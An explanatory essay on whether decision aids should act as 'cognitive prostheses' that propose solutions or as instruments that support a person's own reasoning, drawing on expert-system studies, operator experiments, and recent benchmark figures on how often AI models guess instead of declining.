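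Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and their colleagues built the Antibody Identification Assistant (AIDA) for this task. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1990s pilot study that tested two versions of the system with 32 certified technologists. In the first version, the computer completed parts of the analysis whenever the technologist asked. In the second, the technologists did the analysis themselves while the computer monitored their work and commented on errors. The first version led to 29 percent more errors than the second.

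This comparison is valuable because both groups had a computer's help with the same kind of problem. However, the technologists in the worse-performing group still chose when to use the automation, and it did not give them a complete solution to approve. The result is therefore evidence against automating parts of this task, but doesn't directly measure how a full prosthesis would perform.

Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, then compared the critic with no decision support. Two groups of technologists worked on four antibody cases, and the group with the critic had a significantly lower misdiagnosis rate across the four (p < 0.000005).

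The program's knowledge was not fully adequate for one of the four cases. Technologists with the critic tended to do better on this case too, but Guerlain and colleagues report only a trend, which is weaker evidence than their overall result. They contrast this with brittle systems that automate part of the task, whose users often fail to recover from the machine's faulty reasoning. Their explanation is that someone who does the task has a basis for judging the computer's comments. A technologist who has just ruled out an antibody knows which reactions justified that and can check a comment against them.

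This explanation also fits the pilot study, but neither experiment rules out others. The critic might have helped just by catching slips, which would improve results even if technologists were no better at judging the computer. A stronger test would include more cases in which the program is wrong and count how often people reject its bad comments.

### Interruptions and false alarms

A critic takes up the user's time and attention, and how much depends partly on when it comments. The user may build a great deal on an early mistake if the critic waits until the plan is complete, but a critic that comments at every step may interrupt someone who was about to notice the mistake anyway. Irandoust associates analytical critics with more interference than comparative critics, because analytical critics follow the user through the task while comparative critics wait for at least a partly finished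 solution.

Designers can also let the user decide when to hear from the critic. Fischer and Reeves describe two programs that differ in this. Programmers using LISP-CRITIC selected a piece of their code and asked how to make it easier to read or faster to run. ACTIVIST watched someone using a text editor, inferred what they were trying to do and offered advice without being asked. A critic that waits for a request doesn't interrupt the user, but people rarely ask for help with a mistake they haven't noticed.

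A critic can also raise false alarms. Suppose 10 plans in every 100 contain a serious error, and a critic flags 9 of them, along with 18 of the 90 sound plans. Only one in three of its 27 warnings is right. The designer could make it more selective, so that it flags 6 of the faulty plans and 3 of the sound ones. Two warnings in three would then be right, but the critic would miss 4 serious errors instead of 1. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a missed error does and on whether users keep reading the warnings when most of them are wrong.

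Woods pointed to a related result from studies of automated monitors that alert a person to possible trouble. A monitor's output quickly loses its value as evidence if the monitor is biased toward or against reporting an event, even if it is good at telling one state from another. A software critic that warns too readily could have the same problem. Some researchers whom Irandoust cites think people tolerate criticism better from a computer than from a person, since no colleague has to know about it.

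### The motor example with an instrument

Suppose the technician with the overheating conveyor motor has a display of the motor's heat balance instead of the consultation program. The factory has fitted a temperature sensor to the motor's windings. The display's designer, like the author of the program's rules, never expected anyone to install speed controls.

The current is normal, and the computer estimates from it that the motor is producing about 500 watts of heat. The windings are steady at 100°C above room temperature. A motor at a steady temperature loses heat as fast as it produces it, so this one must be losing 500 ÷ 100 = 5 watts for each degree. According to past records, it normally loses 10 watts for each degree and settles at 500 ÷ 10 = 50°C above room temperature. The display therefore shows normal heat production and half the normal cooling.

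The technician can use these figures to test whether the noisy bearing explains the heat. If the cooling were normal, it would take 100 × 10 = 1,000 watts to keep the windings this hot, so friction in the bearing would have to be producing about 500 watts. The motor would have to supply that energy, so it would draw more current than usual. A fault in the winding insulation that produced this much extra heat would also raise the current, so neither of the consultation program's two suggestions fits a normal current reading.

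The technician now looks for something that could halve the cooling. The vents are clear, but they know that the conveyor, and with it the motor's fan, has run at half speed since Monday. The display doesn't show the conveyor's speed, but it has narrowed the search enough for the technician to see why the speed matters.

To check this, the technician simulates an hour at full speed, with cooling back at 10 watts per degree and heat production about the same. The windings should cool toward 50°C above room temperature. If the remaining difference shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every half hour, they will be 50 + 50 × e⁻² ≈ 57°C above room temperature after an hour. The technician then runs the real conveyor at full speed for an hour and gets a reading close to this, whereas the motor would have stayed hot if the bearing had been the cause.

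The factory still wants to run the conveyor slowly while orders are down, so the technician decides to add a separate electric fan and enters it in the plan at the front of the motor, where there is more room. A critiquing program warns that a fan there would blow against the air from the motor's own fan, and that the plan does nothing about the noisy bearing. The technician moves the new fan to the back and decides to inspect the bearing at the weekend.

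This takes longer than reading a recommendation, and it requires a sensor, past records and a technician who can reason about heat. A technician who didn't know about the change of speed would have learned that the cooling was poor, but might not have found out why. If the bearing had been at fault, the consultation program would have given the right answer sooner.

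## Where the line falls: rival uses of the words and hard cases

The consultation program is clearly a prosthesis, and the heat-balance display for the overheating motor is clearly an instrument, but many real aids are harder to classify. The terms are also confusing, because some researchers use "cognitive prosthesis" to mean almost the opposite of what Woods, Roth and Bennett meant.

### Rival meanings of "prosthesis"

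Usage already varied in 1987. James Reason's title presented prostheses and tools as alternatives, while Woods, Roth and Bennett counted a prosthesis as one kind of cognitive tool. Kenneth Ford, the computer scientist who founded the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, later departed further from the earlier usage. In his 2009 public lecture *Toward Cognitive Prostheses*, he applied the term to systems that amplify people's ability to think and perceive, and compared them to eyeglasses. In the vocabulary of the 1980s, eyeglasses would be an instrument, because the wearer still does the looking.

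Six years later, in *Cognitive Orthoses*, Ford, Hayes and colleagues (2015) split the term in two. An orthosis corrects or amplifies an ability a person has, and a prosthesis replaces one that is missing. They now counted glasses as an orthosis and gave the abacus as an example of a prosthesis. This definition of a prosthesis is close to the older one, but the example departs from the older use, because a person with an abacus chooses the calculation and moves every bead. *On cognitive artifacts*, an anthropologist's essay, similarly compares calculating and measuring devices to a "brain prosthesis", and the comparison is not a criticism.

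The disagreement is mostly about words. Ford and colleagues objected to measuring AI systems against human performance, and likened it to complaining that aircraft don't land in trees. Woods had also rejected treating the machine and the practitioner as competitors. Ford and colleagues therefore recommended building "prostheses" for much the same reasons Woods argued against them.

In *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005), Hollnagel and Woods drew a different contrast, citing the philosopher Don Ihde, between two relations a person can have with an artefact. In an embodiment relation, the artefact extends the body and amplifies what the person can do, as when someone feels the bottom of a muddy pond with a stick. In a hermeneutic relation, the artefact interprets the world for the person, as when someone reads the pond's depth from a sonar screen. Summarising the book in a review for *Cognitive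 systems*, Bade (2008) used "tool" for the embodiment relation and "prosthesis" for the hermeneutic relation.

In Bade's usage the heat-balance display would be a prosthesis, because the technician sees bars that a computer has calculated from sensor readings. Hollnagel and Woods worried that operators who depend on such a display may have only shallow knowledge of the process behind it. Under the older distinction the display is an instrument, because the technician still makes the diagnosis. But a technician can make the diagnosis and still have only shallow knowledge of the process, so calling an aid an instrument doesn't answer Hollnagel and Woods's objection.

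### Apprentices and power tools

Interface designers had a similar debate. In *Where Should the Intelligence in Intelligent Interfaces Be Placed?*, written for a 1986 conference panel, Neches and Kaczmarek contrasted "intelligent apprentice" systems with "power tools". The UNIX Consultant, an apprentice meant mainly for beginners, helped people use the Unix operating system by working out what they were trying to do. COUSIN, a power tool, gave users a powerful set of commands and left them to choose and apply the right ones.

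The contrast between apprentice and power tool divides aids differently from the contrast between prosthesis and instrument, although an apprentice may look like a prosthesis and a power tool like an instrument. Someone who asks the UNIX Consultant how to delete a folder has set the problem and will use the answer in a larger job. The motor program, by contrast, selected the questions. ACTIVIST, the critic program that watched people edit text, inferred their intentions as an apprentice does, but the users did all the editing.

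Two systems represented on the panel combined the designs. In RABBIT, a program for searching databases, the user used power tools to direct an intelligent assistant. KBEmacs, an editor for programmers, also combined them, and Neches and Kaczmarek noted an interest in separating the parts of programming that call for assistance from those that call for tools. If a designer can choose separately for each part of a job, one program can contain both a prosthesis and an instrument.

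### Does the machine just stop at a different stage?

A well-known model offers a systematic way to divide up the job. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, named four functions that a machine can take over:

1. acquiring information
2. analysing it
3. selecting a decision or action
4. carrying out the action

A system can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. Defining an instrument as an aid that stops after analysis, and a prosthesis as one that goes on to select the action, fits the heat-balance display and MYCIN but not INTERNIST-1 or ATTENDING. The distinction would make INTERNIST-1 an instrument, because it named diseases and did not choose treatments, yet it was the original "Greek oracle". ATTENDING did perform the third function, selection, by working out its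 own choices for an anaesthetic, but it commented only after the anaesthetist had entered a plan.

MYCIN also shows that a prosthesis needn't be more automated than an instrument in every function. It left the physician to gather the data and carry out the treatment, whereas the heat-balance display gathers its data automatically through sensors.

The stage at which the machine stops therefore doesn't by itself determine whether it is a prosthesis or an instrument. Parasuraman and colleagues judged designs mainly by their effects on human performance, then by considerations such as reliability and the consequences of wrong actions, rather than ranking them by stage. Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether this type of framework, based on levels of automation, predicts much or helps designers of highly automated systems. They were replying to a defence of such frameworks.

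### Vicente's scale and its limits

Vicente's six forms of computer support also seem to form a single scale from less automation to more. The table applies them to the chlorine leak near a school.

| Form of support | What the computer might do | Vicente's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data communication | Pass every sensor reading and message to everyone | Not classified |
| 2. Filtered communication | Send the planner only the readings from near the school | Not classified |
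| 3. Information tailored to the user | Draw the gas cloud on a map with its arrival time at the school | Instrument |
| 4. Tailored information that adapts to the situation | Highlight the school when the wind turns, and remove roads that the gas will cross | Instrument |
| 5. Expert advice with explanation | Recommend keeping the children inside and list the rules applied | Prosthesis |
| 6. Full automation | Sound the school's alarm without consulting anyone | Not classified |

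Vicente described the order both as computing becoming more sophisticated and as the user becoming less involved. But more sophisticated computing does not always mean less involvement. A model of how gas spreads may need far more computing than a few dozen if-then rules, yet it leaves the planner with more to decide.

The fourth form is also less clearly an instrument than the table suggests. Vicente's examples include withholding information that the user doesn't seem to need and shortening the list of possible actions. If the computer removes a road from the map and the wind then changes, the planner may not think of that road again, even though the computer never recommended a plan.

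Vicente called the distinction a simplification and thought the underlying issue was whether the demands of a task match the resources of those who perform it. A task may demand memory, calculation, local knowledge or speed, and the person and the computer each have a limited supply. Vicente considered it irrelevant whether the aid is a prosthesis or an instrument, as long as the division of work suits both of them. A planner with two minutes to act and no training in how gas spreads may need a recommendation, while one with an hour and a good knowledge of the town may do better with the map.

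Ford and colleagues similarly held that fit matters more than any other characteristic to the performance of an orthosis or prosthesis. They added that some designs fit nearly everyone, while others, like glasses, have to fit the individual.

Matching is the better standard for judging an aid, because it can explain why a prosthesis is sometimes the right choice. But it is hard to apply to a design on paper, since the designer may not know what the task will demand or what the users can do. Vicente kept the simpler distinction between prosthesis and instrument because it made the argument clearer and more convincing. That distinction is also easier to check if broken into questions about who does what.

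### Four test questions

1. Who frames the problem? Someone has to decide what the goal is, which facts count and which actions are possible. The motor program excluded the true cause by having no place for the conveyor's speed.

2. Who proposes a solution first? This is the main difference between a critic and an expert system.

3. What can the person ask of the machine? Some programs only list the rules behind an answer, while others can also predict side effects or test the person's own idea.

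4. What can the person do when the machine fails? They may have other evidence and a way to continue, or the machine may be their only view of the problem.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports a 1999 experiment with a control task in which performance was significantly worse when people and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. The result shows that giving the person a share in every step isn't enough to make an aid a good instrument, though it doesn't show whether the person or the computer should propose options first.

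The questions a person can ask a program depend partly on how the designer builds its knowledge. Vicente, expecting the emergency-planning project to keep its expert system, suggested that the designers base its rules on first principles where they could, and show users the justification for each rule and the strategy by which the program chose its goals. Users could then recognise when a rule of thumb didn't apply. The program would still make the first proposal, but users would be better able to judge it.

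The mathematical biologist David Krakauer classifies tools by how capable people are without them. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Cognitive Artifacts* explains that a competitive artefact improves people's thinking while they have it but leaves them worse off when it is gone. A complementary one, such as the abacus, can become part of how they think, so they keep some of the benefit without it. Ford and colleagues called the abacus a prosthesis, but by Krakauer's test it is one of the safer tools to lose.

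### Five hard cases

| Aid | Who frames the problem | Who proposes first | What the person can ask | What the person can do if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Person | Machine, for each sum | For any sum, but not for reasons | Estimate or use paper |
| Turn-by-turn navigation | Person sets the destination, machine does most of the rest | Machine | For another route | Follow signs or a map |
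| Chess engine | Person chooses the position | Either | How good any move is | Play unaided |
| Alarm that names a fault | Machine | Machine | Usually nothing | Check other readings, if there are any |
| Ranked list of three plans | Usually the machine | Machine | Depends on the program | Make another plan, if there is time |

Whether a calculator is a prosthesis or an instrument depends on the problem. Suppose a nurse has to give a 70-kilogram patient 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram. The dose is 70 × 5 = 350 milligrams, which at 50 milligrams per millilitre is 350 ÷ 50 = 7 millilitres. The calculator is a prosthesis for the arithmetic, because the nurse only enters the figures and reads the result, but it is an instrument for the treatment, because the nurse decides what to calculate and can see that an answer of 70 millilitres must be wrong.

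The heat-balance display did some division for the technician too. Any instrument that calculates solves some smaller problem outright, so calling a machine a "prosthesis" is informative only if we specify which problem it has taken over. The same ambiguity affects a more recent definition, quoted in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025), which says that AI should enhance human capacities and not replace them through automation. A calculator that replaces a nurse's long division also enhances the nurse's ability to work out a dose.

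Navigation software needs no one to gather data. A sensor finds the user's location, and the computer combines it with digital maps to give step-by-step directions, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching* describes. The driver chooses the destination, but the software normally sets the criteria for a good route. Ignoring a turn does little harm because the software recalculates from the car's new position, so the driver is hardly in a double bind. But someone who has followed arrows for an hour may have little idea where they are when the signal fails. A driver who studies the whole map and the traffic before leaving and picks a road is using the same software as an instrument.

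The Association for Psychological Science also describes wearable devices that could guide someone through using a defibrillator. A bystander who has never used one lacks the competence that an instrument requires and has no time to acquire it. Step-by-step instructions suit that person, even though the device giving them is a prosthesis.

A chess engine is a program that searches ahead and scores the possible moves. A player can cheat with one by entering the opponent's moves and playing the engine's replies. The same player can also use it to criticize their own play, by going over a lost game the next day and entering the moves they had considered. The software and its scores are identical in both cases. Leading engines are much stronger than any human, so a player who overrides one will usually play a worse move. But a player who wants to win next month without the engine needs to know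 what was wrong with their own ideas.

An alarm that names a fault diagnoses a problem but doesn't select an action. Suppose an alarm displays "pump failure" whenever the flow in a cooling circuit drops. A blocked filter downstream of the pump would also reduce the flow, but it would raise the pressure just after the pump, whereas a failed pump would lower it. An operator who can see that pressure can correct a wrong diagnosis. If the panel shows only the alarm, an operator who doubts the diagnosis has no reading to check it against. Whether the operator can solve the problem depends on the rest of the panel as well as on the alarm.

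A ranked list of three plans seems to leave the choice to the person. Suppose a program offers a manager these plans for a delivery:

- Plan A costs $10,000 and arrives two days late.
- Plan B costs $14,000 and arrives one day late.
- Plan C costs $20,000 and arrives on time.

If each day of delay is priced at $3,000, the totals are $16,000, $17,000 and $20,000, and A comes first. At $7,000 a day, they are $24,000, $21,000 and $20,000, and the order is reversed. Whoever sets the cost of a day's delay therefore determines the ranking. The best plan may also be missing from the options, such as asking the customer to accept half the goods now and half later.

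Hollnagel and Woods made a similar objection to menus. By Bade's account, they thought a limited set of choices makes a system easier to use in situations the designer anticipated, but becomes a "strait-jacket" in others. A manager who can change the cost of delay, add a fourth plan and have the program evaluate it is much less confined. The list then becomes a starting point for the manager's own planning, even though the machine still produces the first plans.

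### Machines or ways of using them

The chess engine and the navigation software can each be a prosthesis or an instrument without any change to the program, which suggests that the words describe ways of using machines. *Designing for Instrument-Mediated Activity* (Béguin and Rabardel, 2000) takes this view of instruments in general. On this view, an artefact becomes an instrument only through someone's activity, and the instrument consists of the artefact and the user's organised way of acting with it. For example, a wrench becomes a hammer while someone hammers with it. This sense of "instrument" is broader than the 1980s sense, because even a prosthesis would be an instrument for its user.

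Users can sometimes take back control that a designer has given to the machine. Béguin and Rabardel report that pilots who dislike the descent speed their on-board computer proposes sometimes enter a nonexistent tail wind to get a speed they prefer. These pilots use their role as data gatherers to control the result. They can do this only because they supply the wind figure and already know roughly what speed they want. Any other calculation that uses the wind will also start from the false figure.

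A machine can also change how its users work. One engineering firm introduced a computer-aided design program to guide its electrical designers through the whole task and spare them chores such as numbering thousands of wires. Béguin and Rabardel filmed a designer doing the same job on paper and on the computer. On paper, the designer worked in five short cycles, each time reading the specification, sketching a circuit, mentally following the current through it and correcting the sketch. The program required precise entries from the start, because errors in the data were practically impossible to diagnose later.

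On the computer, the designer spent the first three periods of work only producing the circuit and the last three only checking and correcting it. The corrections disrupted the file, so the program could no longer produce its data automatically. The firm's designers had already gone back to drawing on paper and typing in the finished diagrams. They still solved the design problem, but they now gathered data for the program. The filmed comparison covers only one designer, but it offers a plausible reason why the others had also gone back to paper.

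Whether an aid is a prosthesis or an instrument depends on the person, the problem and how the person works with the machine, within limits set by the machine's design. A designer can easily prevent people from using an aid as an instrument, but can't ensure that they will use it as one. A chess engine accepts any position, so a player can copy its moves or use it to test their own. The motor program accepts only answers to its own questions, so even a skilled technician can't use it to test their own ideas.

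## The argument from unforeseen situations

The motor program recommended the wrong repair because the factory had fitted speed controls that its rules didn't cover. People who prefer instruments expect something like this to happen to every prosthesis sooner or later. Vicente gives a compressed version of their argument, which has four premises when written out in full:

1. Every machine meets situations that its designers did not foresee.
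2. The result then depends on the person adapting to the situation.
3. Gathering data and filtering solutions leaves the person badly placed to adapt.
4. An instrument leaves the person better placed, at an acceptable cost in routine cases.

The argument's four premises could all be true even if a program outperformed its users on every familiar problem. But the fourth premise includes a claim about the drawbacks of involving a person, which depend on how well a person and a machine perform together compared with the machine alone.

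### Why expert systems were brittle

Brittleness is a machine's tendency to fail badly in situations its designers did not foresee. A technician who meets an unfamiliar fault usually becomes slower and less sure, but a brittle program may display a wrong answer in the same form and with as high a score as a right one.

Part of the reason is how developers wrote the rules. MYCIN's rules connected symptoms with diseases, but Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) point out in *Expert Systems* that the program had no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment cures it. It therefore had nothing to fall back on when a patient didn't fit the rules. Bobrow and colleagues add that programs of this type often didn't state where their knowledge stopped being valid. A few programs reasoned from first principles, such as Sophie, which could work out how an electronic device should behave and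 which part might be broken, but these were usually too slow for practical problems.

Even a successful expert system needed constant repair. The Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called R1, later XCON, to check orders for its VAX computers. R1 worked out which parts a customer had left out and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. The prototype that the company tested in 1980 had about 750 rules. By 1986 the program had about 3,500. Bobrow and colleagues break down the additions:

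- Almost 40 percent made major refinements to the program's knowledge.
- About 10 percent made minor improvements to its output.
- About 35 percent dealt with new types of computer.
- About 15 percent extended the job, for example to laying out cables.

Roughly half of the new rules therefore improved the program at the job it already had, and the other half followed changes in the products or the job itself. Better interviews with experts might have made some of the first half unnecessary, but no interview in 1980 could have covered computers that the program wasn't yet meant to handle.

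The world can also change so much that a program loses its purpose. Xerox researchers spent three months on a prototype that diagnosed faults in a complicated disk unit, then had to put the project aside for another three. When they returned, the company had replaced the unit with one that a technician could repair by swapping its single circuit board.

The first premise is still too strong. The rules of chess fix every position that can arise, so a chess engine's designers cannot have left out a kind of situation that it will later face. The premise is hard to deny if it is restricted to aids used in factories, hospitals and other open settings. But it shows only that unforeseen situations occur, not that they are common. R1 eventually configured more than 97 percent of VAX-11 orders, for a company that also made the parts.

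### Who has to adapt

When a program fails in an unforeseen situation, Vicente expects the user to "rescue" it by applying their own knowledge of the field. With R1, the company's staff did much of the adapting instead. A group collected reports of problems and sorted them by cause, such as a wrong description of a component, missing knowledge or a mistake in the data. A named person was responsible for correcting each type. This works when the next order is likely to resemble the last one and the customer can wait, but the planner with a chlorine leak near a school has to act before anyone can add a new rule.

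A machine can also stop and leave things in a safe state. The factory can switch off the conveyor with little harm, but a physician can't suspend a patient's infection while someone investigates. To stop, the machine has to detect that it is outside its range. A program with no record of the limits of its knowledge will apply its rules to the strange case and display a conclusion as usual. The person then has to notice that something is wrong.

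The second premise therefore holds best where time is short, there is no safe state and the machine gives no warning. In those conditions, an evaluation should cover both how often the aid goes wrong and what happens afterwards. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) make a similar point about human error in *Behind Human Error*, where they treat detecting errors and recovering from them as no less important than preventing them.

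Some builders of expert systems accepted both premises and designed their programs accordingly. Engineers at Xerox used a program called Pride to design the rollers and belts that carry paper through a copier. Its developers assumed that it would always lack some design knowledge, so they built an assistant rather than an automatic designer. Pride could generate designs and check an engineer's design against constraints, such as the required ratio between the widths of two rollers. If a design broke a constraint and the program's stored advice produced no acceptable change, the program prompted the engineer for guidance. The developers expected an engineer working with Pride to explore more designs in less time than either could alone. In one test, Pride found flaws in an engineer's design, helped locate their source and proposed a design without them.

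### Technicians with an expert system

The third premise is that relying on the prosthesis can make its user less able to adapt. To adapt, a person has to see that the proposed solution doesn't fit, understand the situation well enough to think of another, and have some means of trying it. Someone who has spent the consultation answering a program's questions may have all the relevant readings but no explanation that connects them.

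The study of technicians by Roth and colleagues tested a typical expert system with the people who would use it. Vicente, drawing on the account in the chapter by Woods, Roth and Bennett, lists three circumstances in which the users ran into difficulties:

- The problem was outside the program's competence.
- Special conditions required the user to adapt.
- The program or the user had made an error, and the user had to recover from it.

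The overheating motor is an example of a problem outside the program's competence. Special conditions might arise if the program's instructions called for a reading at a terminal that a previous repair had moved. A technician who knew what the reading was for could take it somewhere else, but one who knew only the instruction might be unable to continue.

Errors in the data can cause trouble even when the designers foresaw the fault. Suppose the technician types 52 amperes instead of 5.2. The program concludes that the motor is badly overloaded and asks a series of questions about the load, each of which is reasonable given the entry. A technician who is following their own line of reasoning will wonder why the program keeps asking about the load, while one who only supplies answers has less reason to question it. The argument against prostheses therefore applies to everyday errors such as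 mistyped numbers as well as to rare events.

Vicente concludes from this study that good performance depended on an active user, and that the prosthesis failed to support that role and even made it harder to take on. The reported difficulties fit this conclusion but don't prove it. Faults that a program can't handle may also be harder than average for people, so technicians might have struggled with them whatever aid they had. To show that the user's role caused the trouble, an experimenter would have to give similar technicians the same faults and vary only the role. The blood-bank pilot study came closer to this. Technologists in that study made more errors when they could have the computer do part of the analysis than when it only commented on their own analysis.

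### Active and passive operators

Idaszak and Hulin (1989), in *Active Participation in Highly Automated Systems*, did vary participants' role, but gave them no decision aid. They had 112 male undergraduates run a simulated process in pairs, starting with 20 minutes of monitoring. The process did not resemble any real plant, so nobody had an advantage from experience.

Each student looked after one half of the process, with 12 or 13 components whose values had to stay within set ranges. A component showed a "limit" when its value was close to leaving its range and an alarm once it had left. The student corrected the value with the arrow keys. A nature film played nearby throughout to give bored students something else to watch.

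The active students learned the rules relating the components, and the experimenters told them to adjust values before an alarm went off. The experimenters told the passive students that the computer would apply the rules and sound the alarms, so they didn't need to watch the screen constantly. Both groups used the same software.

| Measure | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to notice a limit | 6.7 seconds | 8.8 seconds |
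| Average time to notice an alarm | 3.1 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Score on questions about the film, out of 42 | 11.9 | 24.6 |
| Task-related remarks, in pairs told to talk | 106 | 50 |

The passive students noticed problems later and knew much more about the film. But they could draw their half of the process from memory almost as well as the active students, who remembered only about one more component value on average. The active students' advantage seems to have come more from paying attention than from knowing the system better.

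Eight minutes into a second period of monitoring, some components stopped responding to adjustments. Each student then had up to 20 minutes to find the one component whose failure had caused the others. Students could consult a diagram of 25 connected components and test the links between them. This part of the experiment is closer to an unforeseen situation, although the students knew that a failure might occur and had practised on a similar problem.

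Idaszak and Hulin found no overall advantage for the active students in the accuracy or speed of diagnosis, although they credit active participation with better diagnosis in their abstract. The effect of participation on how plausible the students' answers were seemed to depend on whether partners could talk while they worked. Active students who talked gave the most plausible answers, and passive students who talked gave the least plausible. This interaction was not significant at the usual level (p = .08) and was based on far fewer observations than the monitoring results. The active students who talked also took the longest.

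Talking had mixed effects during monitoring too. Students who talked were slower to detect alarms. Active students who talked also appeared to detect limits about a second later, but to make adjustments faster. Passive students who had talked while monitoring later took longer to diagnose the failure. The content of the conversations may explain some of these effects. Nearly half of the passive pairs' remarks had nothing to do with the task, compared with about a tenth of the active pairs'. These results suggest that two inattentive people may distract each other, even though a second person is a common safeguard against one operator's inattention.

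The experiment supports part of the third premise. People who expect a machine to alert them when they are needed will put their attention elsewhere and respond more slowly to the alert. But the experimenters had practically given the passive students permission to watch the film and had taught them less about the rules, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a passive role from the effects of those instructions. A data gatherer is also busier than these students were. The technician using the motor program spends the consultation measuring currents and listening to bearings, which may keep their attention on the motor even if the program chooses the questions.

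Some evidence counts against this argument. Idaszak and Hulin cite a 1987 experiment by Fuld, Liu and Wickens in which people detected errors better when a process ran automatically than when they controlled it by hand. This may be because manual control takes attention that a supervisor can use to look for faults. R1 also seems to have helped the people whose work it took over. Bobrow and colleagues report that the company's technical editors became more productive and more satisfied because they could concentrate on the interesting orders and leave the repetitive ones to the program. But R1 took its data from the customer's order instead of making the editors answer a series of questions. The editors had also learned the job before they had the program, and whether people keep a skill they rarely use is a separate question.

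The two groups of students used identical software, so their results also suggest that designers may not need to rebuild every prosthesis. An organisation could instead teach users how the underlying process works and make them responsible for preventing trouble. This would help users stay attentive, but the motor technician still could not enter a fact for which the program has no question.

### Are current models still brittle?

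Bobrow and colleagues advised developers in 1986 to avoid problems that required common sense, an understanding of English, complex causal relations or knowledge of what people intend. Today's AI assistants handle requests that involve all of these. The technician can tell an assistant that the conveyor has run at half speed since Monday, and the assistant can work out that the fan is moving less air without anyone having written a rule about speed controls. If the argument against prostheses depends on brittleness, it should be much weaker for assistants than it was for expert systems.

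How much weaker depends on how often unforeseen situations still cause trouble and how much harm they do. Suppose that with a prosthesis, people and machine together get 98 percent of routine cases right but only 30 percent of unforeseen ones. With an instrument, they get 95 percent and 60 percent. These figures are invented, and they take the third and fourth premises for granted. If 20 percent of cases are unforeseen, the totals are:

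- prosthesis: 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 30 = 84.4 percent
- instrument: 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88 percent

If only 3 percent of cases are unforeseen, the prosthesis is ahead by about 96 percent to 94. The two are equal when the instrument's total gain in unforeseen cases matches its total loss in routine ones. If *u* is the share of cases that are unforeseen, this happens when 30*u* = 3(1 − *u*), so *u* is 1/11, or about 9 percent. A less brittle machine can therefore reverse the conclusion even though every premise except the claim about cost remains true.

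But failures in unforeseen situations may do more harm than routine mistakes. If each does ten times as much harm, the equation becomes 300*u* = 3(1 − *u*), and the instrument is better when more than about 1 percent of cases are unforeseen. The objection from better models is therefore most convincing for low-stakes work. A designer can also use the same model to answer a technician's what-if questions, so progress in AI improves instruments too.

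The calculation treats the person's chance of rescuing a case as fixed, but that chance depends heavily on whether the machine gives any sign that it cannot handle the case. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures something close to this with its AA-Omniscience test, which contains 3,000 factual questions with open answers, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model that lacks the answer can either guess or decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. A rate of 100 percent would mean that the model never declined a question or gave a partial answer.

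Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis gives rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November 2026 rates of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol.

General ability doesn't explain these differences. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Carbon first on the company's overall index of ability in October. GPT-6.2 Astra overtook it three weeks later, although its guessing rate was more than five times as high. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) had found that GPT-5.5 answered 57 percent of the questions correctly, more than any other model, but had a hallucination rate of 86 percent, compared with 36 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. A model can therefore answer more questions correctly than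 its competitors and still give users less warning when it lacks the answer.

Out of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 would answer 57 correctly and 0.86 × 43 ≈ 37 wrongly, and would decline or partly answer the other 6. The user would have to find the 37 wrong answers among 94 that may look equally good, and how well people do that is a separate question. A model that knew just as much but had Argon's rate of 4 percent instead of 86 percent would give fewer than 2 wrong answers and decline or partly answer about 41 questions. Nearly all of its full answers would be right, and the user would know which questions needed more work.

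However, a test of factual recall covers only part of the problem. An assistant may have all the facts about motors and still recommend a new bearing because nobody has told it the conveyor's speed. There may be no sign that anything is missing, and the assistant isn't guessing at a fact it lacks. A good assistant might ask whether anything has changed recently, which the motor program could not do, but the hallucination rate doesn't measure whether a model asks. Users also need to know what an answer leaves out. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one of its coding tests because it omitted key facts more often.

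Better warnings would make the second premise less demanding, because the person would no longer have to detect every failure unaided, but they would still have to take over the problem. If an assistant reports after an hour that it can't identify the fault, a technician who has been testing their own ideas can continue from the last one, but one who has only taken the readings it requested has to start the diagnosis from the beginning, with the conveyor stopped.

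## How well people filter a machine's solutions

A user who has to find GPT-5.5's wrong answers among its right ones is filtering solutions. Woods expected users of machine experts to face the same task, and wrote in 1985 that very little was known about how well people filter another decision maker's solutions. He asked how much expertise people need to recognise a wrong solution and what cues they might use. For instance, a solution may look odd for the type of problem, or the user may remember that the program usually fails in this situation.

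### Sensitivity and threshold

Woods suggested analysing filtering with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how observers tell a signal from noise. A radar operator, for example, has to decide whether a faint mark on the screen is an aircraft. For a person filtering a machine's solutions, the signal is an error in a solution.

Signal detection theory separates two properties of the person. Sensitivity is how well they can tell wrong solutions from right ones. The threshold, which Woods called the response criterion, is how much evidence of an error they need before they reject a solution. Someone who lowers their threshold catches more wrong solutions but also rejects more right ones, whereas someone who becomes more sensitive can catch more wrong solutions without rejecting more right ones. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*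 that researchers can use the theory to measure the two properties independently, and can apply it to a person, a machine or both together.

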